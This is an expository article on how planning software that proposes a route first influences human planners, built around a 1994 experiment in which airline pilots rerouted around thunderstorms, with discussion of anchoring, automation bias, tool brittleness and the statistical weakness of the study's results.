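# How machine-generated plans shown first affect human planners' judgment

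## What does it mean for a planner to be anchored by a machine's plan?

Five minutes into a summer flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago, an airline pilot finds a solid line of thunderstorms across the route. The storm tops reach 37,000 feet, and the aircraft can climb no higher than 33,000. A map on the screen shows the original route in green and another in orange that bends north around the storm. The computer drew the orange route without being asked, after searching for a path with no turbulence or precipitation. The pilot may accept the orange route, keep the green one or work out another.

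Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave this problem and three others to 30 airline pilots, ten of whom used the version of the software that drew the orange line. Their experiment is the best-known study of whether seeing a machine's plan before working on a problem changes how well people judge that plan and the alternatives to it. The question comes up wherever software proposes a course of action and a person decides whether to follow it. Researchers call the effect anchoring, automation bias or overreliance, terms that overlap but do not mean the same thing.

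### Plans and planning aids

A plan here means a proposed course of action with several linked steps, which the planner judges as a whole and against several goals. A flight plan, for example, sets the aircraft's route and its altitude and heading in each phase of the flight. The route is a series of navigational fixes joined by established airways called "jet routes". It determines what weather and traffic the aircraft meets, and so affects speed, safety, fuel use, arrival time and passenger comfort.

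Much of the research on machine advice deals with judgments simpler than planning. A pathologist who estimates the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample produces one number, and a researcher can check how far off it was. An operator who hears an alarm decides whether the fault is real. In both tasks the possible answers are known from the start. A pilot facing a storm has to think of possible routes before he can compare them, and he cannot choose one that never occurs to him. Even "go north" covers a very large number of specific paths.

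The goals also conflict. In another of the 1994 problems, a detour south of a storm used about 2% more fuel and took three minutes longer than a detour north, and a third of the pilots thought the extra safety justified this because the storm was drifting northeast. Layton and colleagues concluded that in such cases there is "no objective way to say who is right". The choice can't be checked against the outcome when it is made, since the storm has not yet moved. Even afterwards, the outcome is weak evidence of whether the choice was good, because a reckless route sometimes turns out fine.

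A planning aid is software that proposes, completes or evaluates plans while a person keeps the final decision. In *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems*, Smith, Layton and McCoy gave reasons for studying such aids in the cockpit, where goals compete and the future is uncertain. Only the crew has some of the relevant information, such as the view from the window or a report from another aircraft, while the computer handles other information more easily. A tool built on an incomplete model of the world is also liable to be brittle, meaning it works well in the situations its designers modelled but fails, often without warning, in others.

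Designers often address the worry about brittleness by keeping a "human in the loop", a person who must make a decision before the machine's output takes effect. Smith and colleagues quoted a 1988 use of the phrase in which people were "in the loop" because they did the task by hand, without aid. The phrase now also covers someone who only reads a finished proposal and approves it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that a tendency to over-rely on the system can erode the control this person is supposed to have.

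The timing of the machine's plan partly determines how much of the thinking the person does. In a machine-first arrangement, the person sees the plan before forming a view. In an on-request arrangement, the machine proposes a plan only when asked. In a human-first arrangement, the person commits to a view or plan, then sees the machine's and can revise their own. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, sorted 131 sequences of interaction along these lines. Machine-first was the most common pattern, with 67 sequences, compared with 28 for human-first and 25 in which the user had to request something from the AI. Only three of those 25 let people choose whether to ask for the AI's answer.

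Layton and colleagues tested three versions of one tool, with ten pilots on each. The first group sketched their own routes while the computer filled in fuel, times and altitudes. The second could also request the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and precipitation. The third had both functions and also received a suggested route as soon as the software detected a problem with the original. No group planned alone before seeing the computer's proposal, which limits what the experiment can show about timing.

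### Anchoring

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described the classic demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100, then asked about an unrelated quantity, such as the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries. Subjects first said whether the true figure was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then moved up or down from that number to an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

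Anchoring is this pull of a value or proposal seen early on later judgment. In the example, the arbitrary starting points were 55 points apart and the estimates were 20 points apart, so a little over a third of the difference carried over to the estimates.

People can also anchor on their own partial work. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1, and 512 among students who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little from the partial result. Planners could anchor on their own first sketch in the same way, so making them plan before they see the machine's proposal may replace one anchor with another.

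Tversky and Kahneman also described how anchoring affects planning in general. A plan usually succeeds only if every step does, and people who start from the odds of a single step don't lower their estimate enough. Drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time, has a probability of 0.48, yet most subjects preferred to bet on that rather than on a single draw with a probability of 0.50. A plan in which each step looks safe can therefore seem safer than it is.

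Unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, a machine's plan normally carries information, so moving towards it is often right. According to earlier research summarised in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), going about halfway towards advice is generally reasonable when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own first estimate, but people on average go only about 30% of the way. A planner who ends up close to the machine's plan may have reasoned well.

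Measuring the pull is also harder for plans than for numbers. With numbers, researchers use the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person moves after seeing it:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A pathologist who first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees a machine estimate of 60%, and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Routes have no such scale, since a route halfway between one north of a storm and one south of it would go through the storm.

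Evidence of anchoring on plans therefore has to come from comparing people. Calling a group of planners anchored means claiming that they chose the machine's plan, or something close to it, more often than similar planners who never saw it, and that they did so because it served as their starting point. The difference in choices is easy to count, but its cause is harder to establish. Layton and colleagues looked at what each version of the tool led their pilots to examine, and did not themselves explain the pilots' choices by anchoring. Whether anchoring is the right explanation remains open.

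### Automation bias and overreliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice (a commission error) or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an omission error). Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students worked through a simplified flying task in which they kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did.

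Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though they had accurate gauges in front of them, and only one student followed none. On average, the students put the aid's accuracy at about 82%, below the true figure of 94%, so these errors did not come from blind faith in it.

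Anchoring requires a proposal, which need not come from a machine, as the wheel of fortune shows. Automation bias requires a machine but can occur when nothing has been proposed, such as when a person misses a fault because an aid failed to flag it. Both can be involved when a person follows a machine's poor suggestion, but anchoring is one of several possible explanations, and another is that the person never checked the suggestion.

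Some researchers treat anchoring as one facet of automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues note this usage but measured the two separately. In their study, 28 pathology experts estimated tumour-cell percentages alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate on view. They counted a case as automation bias when a wrong AI estimate overturned a correct first judgment, which happened in about 7% of cases. They measured anchoring by how heavily the AI's number weighed in the final estimate, whether the AI was right or wrong, and found that it weighed nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. An expert who receives good advice can therefore show strong anchoring without any automation bias.

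Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of automation bias. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), it is the only psychological bias the Act names.

Overreliance is the broadest of the three terms. It means accepting machine output more often than its quality warrants. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish overreliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. A person may rely on a tool they do not much trust, for instance to save time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the usual way of scoring reliance, in which people over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. This works when advice is plainly correct or incorrect. Ibrahim and colleagues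 observe that overreliance becomes harder to detect where no clear benchmark exists, and a choice between two defensible routes has no such benchmark.

Calling a planner "anchored" describes the planner's behaviour but doesn't explain it. Layton and colleagues made this complaint in 1994 about "overreliant" and "overtrusting", which they called rather shallow labels. Saying that a pilot accepted a poor route because he was overreliant is circular, since "overreliant" just means that he accepted it too readily. A designer who wants to fix the tool needs to know what the pilot failed to look at or think about.

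### Influence, harm and order

Discussions of machine-first planning often conflate three claims that need different evidence and lead to different remedies. The first is that seeing a machine's plan changes what people choose. The second is that the change makes their choices worse. The third is that showing the plan before people have thought for themselves has a larger effect than showing it afterwards.

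Influence is the easiest to test, because it takes one group that sees the machine's plan and a similar group that does not. In the storm problem that opened this section, 18 of the 20 pilots whose software could find routes chose the computer's route, compared with two of the ten who had to sketch their own. Most of those ten stayed farther from the storm. But all the routes were reasonable, so the route-finding tool changed the pilots' choices without clearly making them worse.

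To show harm, a researcher also needs a standard of quality that does not depend on the machine. Even a single tool's effect can vary from case to case. The flight-planning software helped pilots find a better route in one of the other problems and drew some of them to a poor one in the next. The team therefore asked, when they repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, when suggestions influence planning "either in a beneficial or adverse manner".

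Skitka's students did better overall with the aid than without it, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84, despite all the errors it led them into. On the 88 events that the aid handled properly, it raised the rate of correct responses by about 13 percentage points. On the 12 that it got wrong or missed, it lowered the rate by about 52 points. By a rough calculation from these figures, if people went on treating the aid in the same way, it would no longer improve their overall results once it failed on roughly one event in five. People might well grow warier as failures mounted, so the figure is only illustrative. An aid can therefore improve decisions overall and still mislead people in the same experiment. Which effect matters more depends on how common the bad cases are and how much harm each one does.

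The claim that order matters is the hardest to test, because both groups have to see the same machine plan, one before committing to a view and the other after. Comparing people who saw a suggestion with people who didn't cannot settle it, however large the difference. If order matters, a designer could keep the machine's plan and show it later. Otherwise, delaying the plan adds time without any benefit.

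In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied whether it matters if clinicians reading medical images see the AI's advice before or after making their own judgment. The wider evidence on order is mixed. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) cite several studies that found more anchoring when the AI's recommendation came first, and one that found no significant difference in accuracy between the two orders. They also cite work in which radiologists who judged first used the AI's advice less, even though the AI was more accurate.

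## Why do planning aids propose poor plans in cases nobody foresaw?

Showing a planner the machine's plan first does little harm when the plan is good. But planning aids sometimes propose bad plans even when the program works exactly as written, because of how designers build them.

A designer first chooses the model's variables, which are the features of the world the program will represent, such as the positions of storms and the strength of turbulence. The designer then sets constraints, which every acceptable plan must satisfy, and an objective, which is the quantity to minimise or maximise. A route-planning program might minimise distance while keeping turbulence below a limit. When it runs, the program searches the plans that satisfy the constraints and returns the one that does best on the objective.

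Anything the designer left out of the model cannot affect the plan it produces. If the model has no variable for how reliable the forecast is, the program returns the same route whether the forecasters are nearly certain or close to guessing. On most days the omission makes no difference, and the model's best route is a good one to fly. When it does matter, the pilot still sees the same kind of line on the map, with equally precise figures for fuel and arrival time. A brittle tool fails without warning because it would need the missing information to detect the problem.

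### The route finder

Layton and colleagues' software, the Flight Planning Testbed, made one large simplification of this kind by treating the weather forecast as fact. Its route finder looked for the shortest route within the pilot's limits on turbulence and precipitation. (*Enroute Flight Planning*, a progress report on the project by Smith and McCoy (1991), describes the objective as minimum fuel, but the flaw is the same either way.)

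In symbols, let $\hat{w}$ be the forecast weather and $F(\hat{w})$ the set of routes that stay within the pilot's limits if the forecast comes true. The tool returns

$$r_{\text{tool}} = \underset{r \,\in\, F(\hat{w})}{\arg\min}\ \text{length}(r)$$

This formula includes only one weather pattern, so a route that clears a forecast storm by two miles is as acceptable as one that clears it by a hundred. Minimising distance makes the problem worse, because the shortest way around a storm runs along its edge. The tool will therefore tend to favour the routes that leave the least room for error in the forecast.

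*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer account of the pilot experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, reports that the software notified the pilot when it could find no route within the limits. That check detects a conflict inside the model, but not a route that meets every limit only if the forecast is right.

The tool proposed such a route in the third of the four test problems, a summer flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. Thunderstorms were scattered over a wide area, some too tall for the aircraft to fly over. When the limits allowed no turbulence or precipitation, the tool returned an eastern route that passed between two large, severe storms and very close to the forecast position of an intense one. Summer storms in Texas change quickly, and these two could have merged. When the limits allowed light turbulence and light precipitation,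 the tool returned a western route, which the researchers considered more reasonable.

The stricter limits, which allowed only perfectly smooth air, produced the more dangerous route even though they seem more cautious. That eastern route passed between two severe storms. Loosening the limits can only add routes to the search, so the eastern route was still available when the tool returned the western one. If the search worked as described, the western route was at least as short, and the stricter limits had excluded it because the forecast showed some light turbulence or rain along it.

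The researchers foresaw this case. They built the problem from real weather data and chose it because the tool's suggestion was poor. They also knew what the tool lacked. The longer account lists what a full description of a flight-planning problem needs, including measures of forecast uncertainty as well as the best guess. A design paper attached to Smith and McCoy's report includes a minimum distance from thunderstorms among the limits a pilot might want to set, but the version that pilots tested had no such limit. The same paper quotes a crew in a flight simulator saying "I'm not wild about going between those things" while looking at two storms less than 20 miles apart.

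Lack of foresight is therefore only one of the causes of brittleness, and Smith and McCoy describe four. A designer may fail to think of a type of situation, or may think of it but misjudge how the program will respond. A designer may also knowingly build a simpler model for lack of time, money or a workable method, or may know the right design but make a mistake in specifying it. Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, gives nearly the same list six years later. The route finder's designers knowingly simplified it. They had already thought of the scenario but lacked a way to make the program reason about it, so thinking up more scenarios would not have fixed the problem. The pilot can't tell from the screen whether a tool has a gap, or which kind.

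### What treating a forecast as a fact can cost

An invented example illustrates the flaw. Two routes lead to the same airport, and each has a penalty that combines fuel, delay and danger on one scale, which is hard to do in practice. The eastern route runs through a gap between storms. Its penalty is 100 units if the gap stays open, as forecast, but there is a 25% chance that the gap closes, which adds 300. The western route goes around the storms, and its penalty is 115 units whether or not the gap closes.

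| Route | Cost if the gap stays open (75%) | Cost if the gap closes (25%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 100 | 400 | 175 |
| West | 115 | 115 | 115 |

A planner that treats the forecast as a fact looks only at the column for an open gap, compares 100 with 115 and picks east. A planner that weighs both outcomes by their probability picks west:

$$0.75 \times 100 + 0.25 \times 400 = 175 > 115$$

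East is the better choice only if the chance of closure is below 5%, the point at which $100 + 300p = 115$. A forecast can easily be right most of the time and still be wrong more than 5% of the time.

Pilots who used the tool would not quickly discover its mistake. The eastern route has the lower cost on three flights out of four, and those good outcomes would build their confidence in a bad rule. If the chance of closure were only 10%, east would still be the worse choice, with an expected cost of 130, but a pilot who flew it ten times would have about a 35% chance of never seeing the gap close.

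The example is unfavorable to the eastern route in one respect, because a pilot can change a flight plan after takeoff. If the pilot could watch the gap and turn away in time for an extra 60 units instead of 300, the expected cost of going east would fall to 115, the same as going west. The choice then depends on how late the pilot can change course and what that would cost. Smith and McCoy quote one pilot who reasoned this way, preferring to pass west of a storm because it left "a lot more options". Another asked where the forecast had come from "and how reliable is it?" The route finder computed neither the flexibility of a route nor the reliability of the forecast, so it was left to the pilot to consider them.

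### The argument from brittleness

Smith calls a person in the loop the typical "safety valve" for a tool like this, and reports data suggesting that it can fail when it is most needed. The argument runs as follows:

1. Designers cannot build a model that covers every case their tool will meet.
2. Organisations therefore keep a person in the loop to catch the tool's bad proposals.
3. Seeing a proposal early changes how that person assesses the situation and weighs the alternatives.
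4. The safeguard is therefore weakest in the cases it exists for.

The flight-planning researchers' own oversight supports the claim about designers. Before the experiment, Layton and colleagues predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about forecast uncertainty. Although they were specialists studying this effect and had written the scenario themselves, they did not notice that the prediction applied to their first problem, the storm on the way from Portland. They therefore failed to predict that pilots who sketched their routes would keep farther away from the storm. They admitted that they had overlooked the uncertainty in much the same way as the pilots who received suggestions.

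Designers can widen the model when they find a gap. The expert systems of the 1980s, programs that applied rules drawn from human specialists, show both the promise and the limits of doing so. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observed in *Expert Systems* that such programs often didn't specify the limits of their knowledge. The medical program Mycin, for example, linked symptoms to diseases by rules but had no model of how a disease causes its symptoms, so it had nothing more basic to reason from when a patient's illness fell outside the rules.

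The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation successfully expanded a model to cover more cases. Its program R1, later called XCON, checked customers' orders for VAX computers and added any missing parts. The first prototype had roughly 750 rules in 1980. After more than 50 person-years of work, the program had about 3,500 rules and could configure over 97% of the orders for one family of machines. According to Bobrow and colleagues, somewhat less than 40% of the added rules made major refinements to the program's existing knowledge, and about 35% covered new types of computer. Maintenance remained expensive, but the savings more than justified it.

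But XCON's conditions suited this method. The company made the computers and kept a database of the parts. Wrong configurations were usually noticed, because a machine with a missing part holds up delivery. A group at the company sorted the reported problems and assigned each type to a particular person to fix. A risky flight route that happens to work out, however, produces no complaint, so nobody learns that the model needs a new variable. Widening a model repairs the gaps that people have noticed, and it works best where failures are frequent, visible and minor enough to learn from.

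Designers could also have improved the route finder. Layton and colleagues suggested that the software might withhold any route that passed too close to a developing storm, as a crude allowance for error. They also wrote that adequate methods for reasoning about such uncertain events did not exist, but that judgment dates from 1994 and is a poor guide to what designers can do now. A better weather model might fix this flaw, but it would still leave out other things, so the claim that no model covers every case would still hold.

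A second reply is that pilots and dispatchers also make mistakes, and can consider only so many routes in the time available. One pilot who had to sketch his own route to San Antonio went so far around the storms that he used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Another chose the poor eastern route without any suggestion from the computer. For this reason, Layton and colleagues called the extreme version of the case for manual work a "straw man". Smith and McCoy add that if a computer could solve every problem perfectly and on time, keeping a person in the loop would be silly. Since neither is perfect, they argue, designers have to compare the two for each type of situation, considering how likely the situation is and how bad a mistake would be.

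This reply refutes the idea that more human work always means better plans. It does less to weaken the argument above, which requires only that the person's mistakes differ from the tool's. Two fallible checks can be much safer than one if they rarely fail together. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment by Lehner and Zirk on simulated stock purchases that supports this. People who understood well how an expert system worked did better with it when they and the program used different methods to solve the problem. Showing a proposal early may erase this difference. A pilot who starts from the tool's route and checks it against the tool's forecast is repeating part of the tool's reasoning.

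The same experiments provide evidence that proposals shape people's thinking. Four of the ten pilots who automatically received the eastern route chose it, compared with one of the ten who had to sketch a route. The groups were small, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but Smith reports that proposals influenced dispatchers' decisions as well as pilots'.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that the safeguard is weakest in brittle cases. If early proposals pull people's judgment equally strongly in every case, the safeguard is equally weak in every case, but its weakness does no harm when the proposal is good. Showing that it is weakest in brittle cases would take evidence that people check less well there than elsewhere. One plausible reason they might is that the pilot has to think of the consideration the tool omitted, and nothing on the orange line brings it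 to mind, whereas an arithmetic error could show up as an odd fuel figure. But this is a hypothesis about how people search for errors, and comparing choices on a single bad route can't test it.

An estimate of how often pilots catch bad routes when they plan alone does not apply to pilots who have already seen the computer's route. A designer who relies on it will overestimate how much protection the pilot provides against bad routes.

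### Designing for the tool's limits

Smith continued to work on the problem for decades and increasingly asked about the people using brittle tools. His publication list in *Personal favorites from our work at OSU* includes a 1996 paper on brittle expert systems in immunohematology, where laboratory staff identify antibodies in patients' blood, and a 2020 paper on unintended effects of automation on its users. A 2018 book chapter is titled "Making brittle technologies useful".

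In *Making Brittle Technologies Useful*, Smith, Miller and colleagues (2017) use the term "competence envelope" for the range of situations a technology can handle. They set out to discuss how a system's design affects people's performance outside that envelope, and how designers can make the person and the tool together robust to such situations. This approach assumes that the tool will sometimes be wrong. Improving its model is still worthwhile, but designers also have to plan what the user will see and do when the model fails.

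A user's options depend on whether the tool offers one plan or several. When it offers a single risky plan, the user may be able to see the evidence against it. The pilots' map showed the two storms beside the eastern route, so a pilot who looked closely and thought about how storms develop could reject the route without knowing anything about the software.

An incomplete set of plans is harder to spot than a faulty plan. If a tool shows three safe routes but omits a better fourth, checking each of the three against the weather will reveal nothing wrong. To notice the omission, the planner must think of the missing route or at least suspect that one exists. The same problem can arise with a tool that lists possible events, as the military planning aid Weasel does with enemy courses of action. A commander may prepare for everything on the list and meet something else.

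The Flight Planning Testbed could fail in both ways at once. The eastern route was risky, and a pilot who never changed the strict limits or sketched a route would never see the western one. The software also restricted sketched routes to established airways, although crews can normally ask air traffic control for permission to fly directly between two points. A tool that only draws routes also cannot propose waiting for the weather to clear, however good its search. One pilot said he would have preferred to wait, although in the San Antonio problem the flight had already taken off and could no longer be held on the ground.

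### Planners without a fixed model

A language model that writes plans doesn't fit this account neatly, because nobody has listed the variables it takes into account. A crew could type in a report from another aircraft, which the route finder had no way to accept, and the model might use it. No information is excluded in advance, but none is guaranteed to affect the plan. For example, the uncertainty of a forecast may shape one plan but not the next after a small change in the wording of the request.

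This has a drawback for the person checking the plan. The route finder always ignored forecast uncertainty, so a pilot who learned this could allow for it every time. With a language model, one good plan is weaker evidence that the next has taken the same things into account. The text can also include a risk that had no influence on the plan, so a sentence about uncertain weather does not prove that the route allows for it. If the language model passes the problem to a conventional optimiser, the plan will again leave out whatever the optimiser always ignores, along with anything lost in translating the problem.

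People can lose access to evidence when software takes over more of the job. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), AI that completes an entire function, from gathering data to carrying out actions, leaves people furthest out of the loop. Layton's pilots received a poor route but could still check the weather maps themselves. If an AI system also selects the information its reviewer sees, anything it missed while planning may be missing from the review too.

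## What did pilots and dispatchers do when the computer proposed a route first?

Of the ten pilots who automatically received the computer's poor route to San Antonio, six rejected it and four chose it. The best-known finding about showing planners a machine's plan first centres on those four, so it depends heavily on how Layton and colleagues ran the experiment and whom they compared the four with.

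### The sessions

The 30 pilots were male volunteers from eight major airlines, and Smith and colleagues report that each was paid for a three-hour session. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, ranging from 1,200 to 28,000. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each version of the software: one with sketching only, one that added routes on request, and one that also suggested a route automatically.

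Each pilot used only one version, which was sensible because a pilot who has already solved a case can't see it for the first time again with a different tool. Every comparison is therefore between different people, and in a group of ten, a couple of unusually careful or careless pilots can shift a result. The researchers saw no apparent link between pilots' experience and their performance, but they could easily have missed one in a sample this small.

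Training took about half of the session. The pilots then worked at a Macintosh with two colour screens. One showed a map of the United States with either the current weather or the forecast for an hour ahead. The other listed the legs of a route with their altitudes and turbulence, and compared up to four routes by arrival time, distance and remaining fuel. Smith and McCoy gave the simulated aircraft the speed and fuel consumption of a Boeing 757 so that the figures would not conflict with what pilots expected. The pilots thought aloud as they worked, while a camera recorded them and the program logged the time of every action. After the last of the four cases, the researchers asked the pilots to judge the full range of possible routes for each case, including routes they had not explored.

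Everyone worked through the same four cases in the same order. For each case, a researcher read out a short scenario that ended by instructing the participant to decide what the aircraft should do. In two more sentences, the researcher told pilots in the automatic group that the orange route was the computer's suggestion and that they were free to reject it.

The person running the study announced the computer's route to the automatic group in neutral wording, whereas on-request pilots got their routes from a menu they operated themselves. Some people will take an option more seriously when an experimenter reads it aloud, so any difference between the two groups could come from the announcement as well as from the timing.

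### Three flights with a sound suggestion

The first case was the storm on the way from Portland. All 30 pilots went north of it. Nine of the ten pilots in each of the two groups with a route finder took the computer's route, compared with two of the ten sketchers. If the software version had made no difference, a split as uneven as two against nine would arise by chance only about 0.5% of the time.

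In the second case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago, met a line of thunderstorms eight minutes after takeoff. The southern storm looked smaller on the map, which made a southern detour tempting. The two detours were nearly the same length, but the northern one had a tailwind and the southern one a headwind. The researchers expected this to mislead pilots who had to find their own route. Four of the ten sketchers flew south, compared with one on-request pilot and none of the automatic group. The southern routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the sketchers never opened the wind map.

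The computer's proposals helped here, but perhaps partly by luck. The pilots who accepted the northern route got a good result because of the wind. The project's own accounts differ on whether the route finder minimised distance or fuel. If it minimised distance, the wind had no influence on which side of the storm it picked, and on a day with the opposite winds it would have picked the slower side.

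In the last of the four cases, a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans faced a single storm near Dallas. The shortest way around was to the north, but that broke one of the pilots' standard rules, to pass upwind of a thunderstorm. A pilot could also fly over this storm and accept some turbulence. The computer's route went north. Seven of the ten pilots in the automatic group also went north, compared with five of the ten in each of the sketching and on-request groups. Two pilots in the automatic group and four in each of the other groups went south. One pilot in each group stayed on the original track at a higher altitude.

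Layton and colleagues did not attach much importance to the automatic group's small lead. They suggested that the software mattered less here because there were far fewer routes to choose from. The computer's proposal also had little influence on one on-request pilot. He asked for a route and got the northern one, then relaxed his limits, asked again and got the same one. After thinking through how the forecast might go wrong, he flew south.

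Layton and colleagues considered every plan the pilots chose in these three cases acceptable, though some wasted fuel. The pilots liked the software. One wished his airline already had it and said, "You'd have to kill guys to get them off of it." This is good evidence that the tool was pleasant to use, but the pilots couldn't know how it had affected their choices.

### The flight to San Antonio

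Every route in the third case had drawbacks. Storm tops across the area ranged from 28,000 to 43,000 feet, and one of the tallest storms was directly on the original route, too high to fly over. A pilot who avoided the early storms had to pass worse ones later. The automatic group started with the computer's eastern route, which ran between two severe storms.

Four pilots who were shown a route automatically chose the eastern route, as did three who got routes on request and one who only sketched. In the abstract of their longer account, Smith and colleagues summarize this result by saying that a design "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan.

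That ratio depends on one sketcher, identified as S6, who built the eastern route leg by leg. He had also flown south in the Oakland case after sketching only one route. If one more sketcher had done the same as S6 here, the ratio would have been two to one, and if S6 had chosen differently, there would have been no ratio to report.

Layton and colleagues end their article with a different figure, the ability of a design "to induce 40% of the pilots" to select a poor plan. This overstates the design's effect, because some pilots in the automatic group would presumably have chosen the eastern route on their own, as S6 did. If the sketchers are a fair comparison, one of the four would have done so, and the suggestion accounts for about 30 percentage points.

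The researchers also grouped every final choice other than the eastern route into a single category. The nine sketchers in that category chose widely different routes, including the wasteful detour around the entire storm. So although fewer sketchers chose the bad eastern route, the counts don't show whether more of them chose a good one.

Calling the eastern route bad is a judgment. The researchers had decided before the experiment that it was poor, and some pilots later agreed. According to Smith and McCoy's report from December 1991, when the study was nearly finished, the four pilots in the automatic condition concluded afterwards that their choice had been very poor. S6 also said that a western route was clearly better.

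These second thoughts are useful because they come from experts who had just made the opposite choice. They are not fully independent of the researchers, though, because the pilots gave them when interviewers asked about routes they had passed over. Being asked may have led the pilots to think something was wrong with their first answer. A better check would have been an outside panel of pilots who rated the routes without knowing which one the computer had proposed.

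### How much ten pilots per group can show

Layton and colleagues gave significance tests for the route choices in the first two cases, but not in the third. If the software made no difference, and five of the twenty pilots in the sketching and automatic groups would have flown the eastern route with either version, random assignment would split those five at least as unevenly as one and four about 30% of the time (two-sided Fisher exact test, $p \approx 0.30$).

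More generous calculations give lower figures. The researchers had predicted that the suggestion would draw some pilots to the eastern route, so one could ignore splits in the other direction, which halves the figure to 15%. Or one could pool the on-request and automatic groups, where seven of twenty pilots chose the eastern route, and compare them with the sketchers, where one of ten did, which gives 21%. None of these results would normally count as evidence of a difference.

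These results aren't evidence that the suggestion was harmless either. The 95% confidence interval for the 30-percentage-point gap runs from about −8 to 60, so the data are compatible with a slight benefit and with a very large harm. The study was too small, because even if the true rates were 10% and 40%, an experiment with ten pilots per group would produce a significant result only about 15% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 32 pilots per group.

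The Oakland result is also weaker than it first appears. Layton and colleagues reported a chi-square test that just reached significance (p = 0.044). That test uses an approximation that is unreliable when expected counts are small, and here fewer than two southern routes per group would be expected if the route finder made no difference. An exact test across the three groups gives a p-value of about 0.09. The result is stronger when the two groups that had a route finder are pooled. One of those twenty pilots flew south, compared with four of the ten sketchers, which gives an exact p-value of 0.03. The statistical evidence that the route finder helped pilots over Oakland is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that it misled them over Texas.

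The table below gives the number of pilots in each group of ten who chose the computer's route. For the flights to Joliet and New Orleans, the numbers include every pilot who chose the same side of the storm as the computer.

| Flight | The computer's proposal | Sketching only | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | Northern route, sound | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | North of the storm, faster | 6 | 9 | 10 |
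| Cheyenne to San Antonio | Eastern route, poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | North of the storm, defensible | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In every row, the automatic group chose the computer's route at least as often as the on-request group, which chose it at least as often as the sketchers. This consistency makes it more plausible that the San Antonio result reflects a real effect, but the support is limited because the same 30 people produced all four rows, and a group of independent-minded people would tend to follow the computer less in every case.

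### A plan against no plan

In total, the sketchers went with the computer in 14 of 40 choices, the on-request pilots in 26 and the automatic pilots in 30. These totals mix different kinds of choices and are too crude for a significance test, but the large gap is clearly between pilots who had a route finder and those who had none.

The sketchers never saw a route from the computer, so we can't use their choices to judge whether its timing mattered. Measuring the effect of an unprompted plan requires comparing the automatic group with the on-request group, which had four and three pilots in the San Antonio case. The interval for the difference is again very wide, from about −28 to 45 percentage points. If the true rates were 40% and 30%, reliably detecting the difference would take some 350 pilots per group.

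Even this comparison mixes the effect of when pilots saw a route with the effect of which route they saw. Every pilot who was shown a route automatically got the eastern one, but pilots who requested a route got one that depended on the limits they set. One of them asked for at most light turbulence and light precipitation. The computer returned the western route and he took it, so he never had to resist a bad suggestion. Another asked for no turbulence and no precipitation and got the eastern route, which was a bad suggestion. He then sketched a western route, revised it, studied how the weather was moving, and settled on a route similar to the first pilot's.

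If several on-request pilots never saw the eastern route, then three choices out of ten may mean it strongly influenced those who did. A fair test would compare the automatic group only with on-request pilots who had received the same route, but those pilots had selected themselves by asking for the strictest limits, and there may be only a few of them. The experiment can't separate the two influences.

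Many on-request pilots also used the route finder early, after a brief look at the weather. Unlike the automatic group, they had to ask for a route, and sometimes they had already decided on a general direction. In the Portland case, for instance, one pilot looked at the radar, said he wanted to go north, and then asked for a route. He had chosen a direction but had not committed to a plan of his own before seeing the computer's.

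The counts also changed between reports. In the December 1991 report, Smith and McCoy gave provisional results for the San Antonio case: one of seven sketchers, none of nine on-request pilots and four of ten automatic pilots had chosen the eastern route. The published figure for the on-request group is three of ten. The additional pilot can account for only one of those three, so the researchers must have reclassified at least two of the earlier nine. Perhaps they changed which routes counted as eastern. Neither of the later accounts explains the difference.

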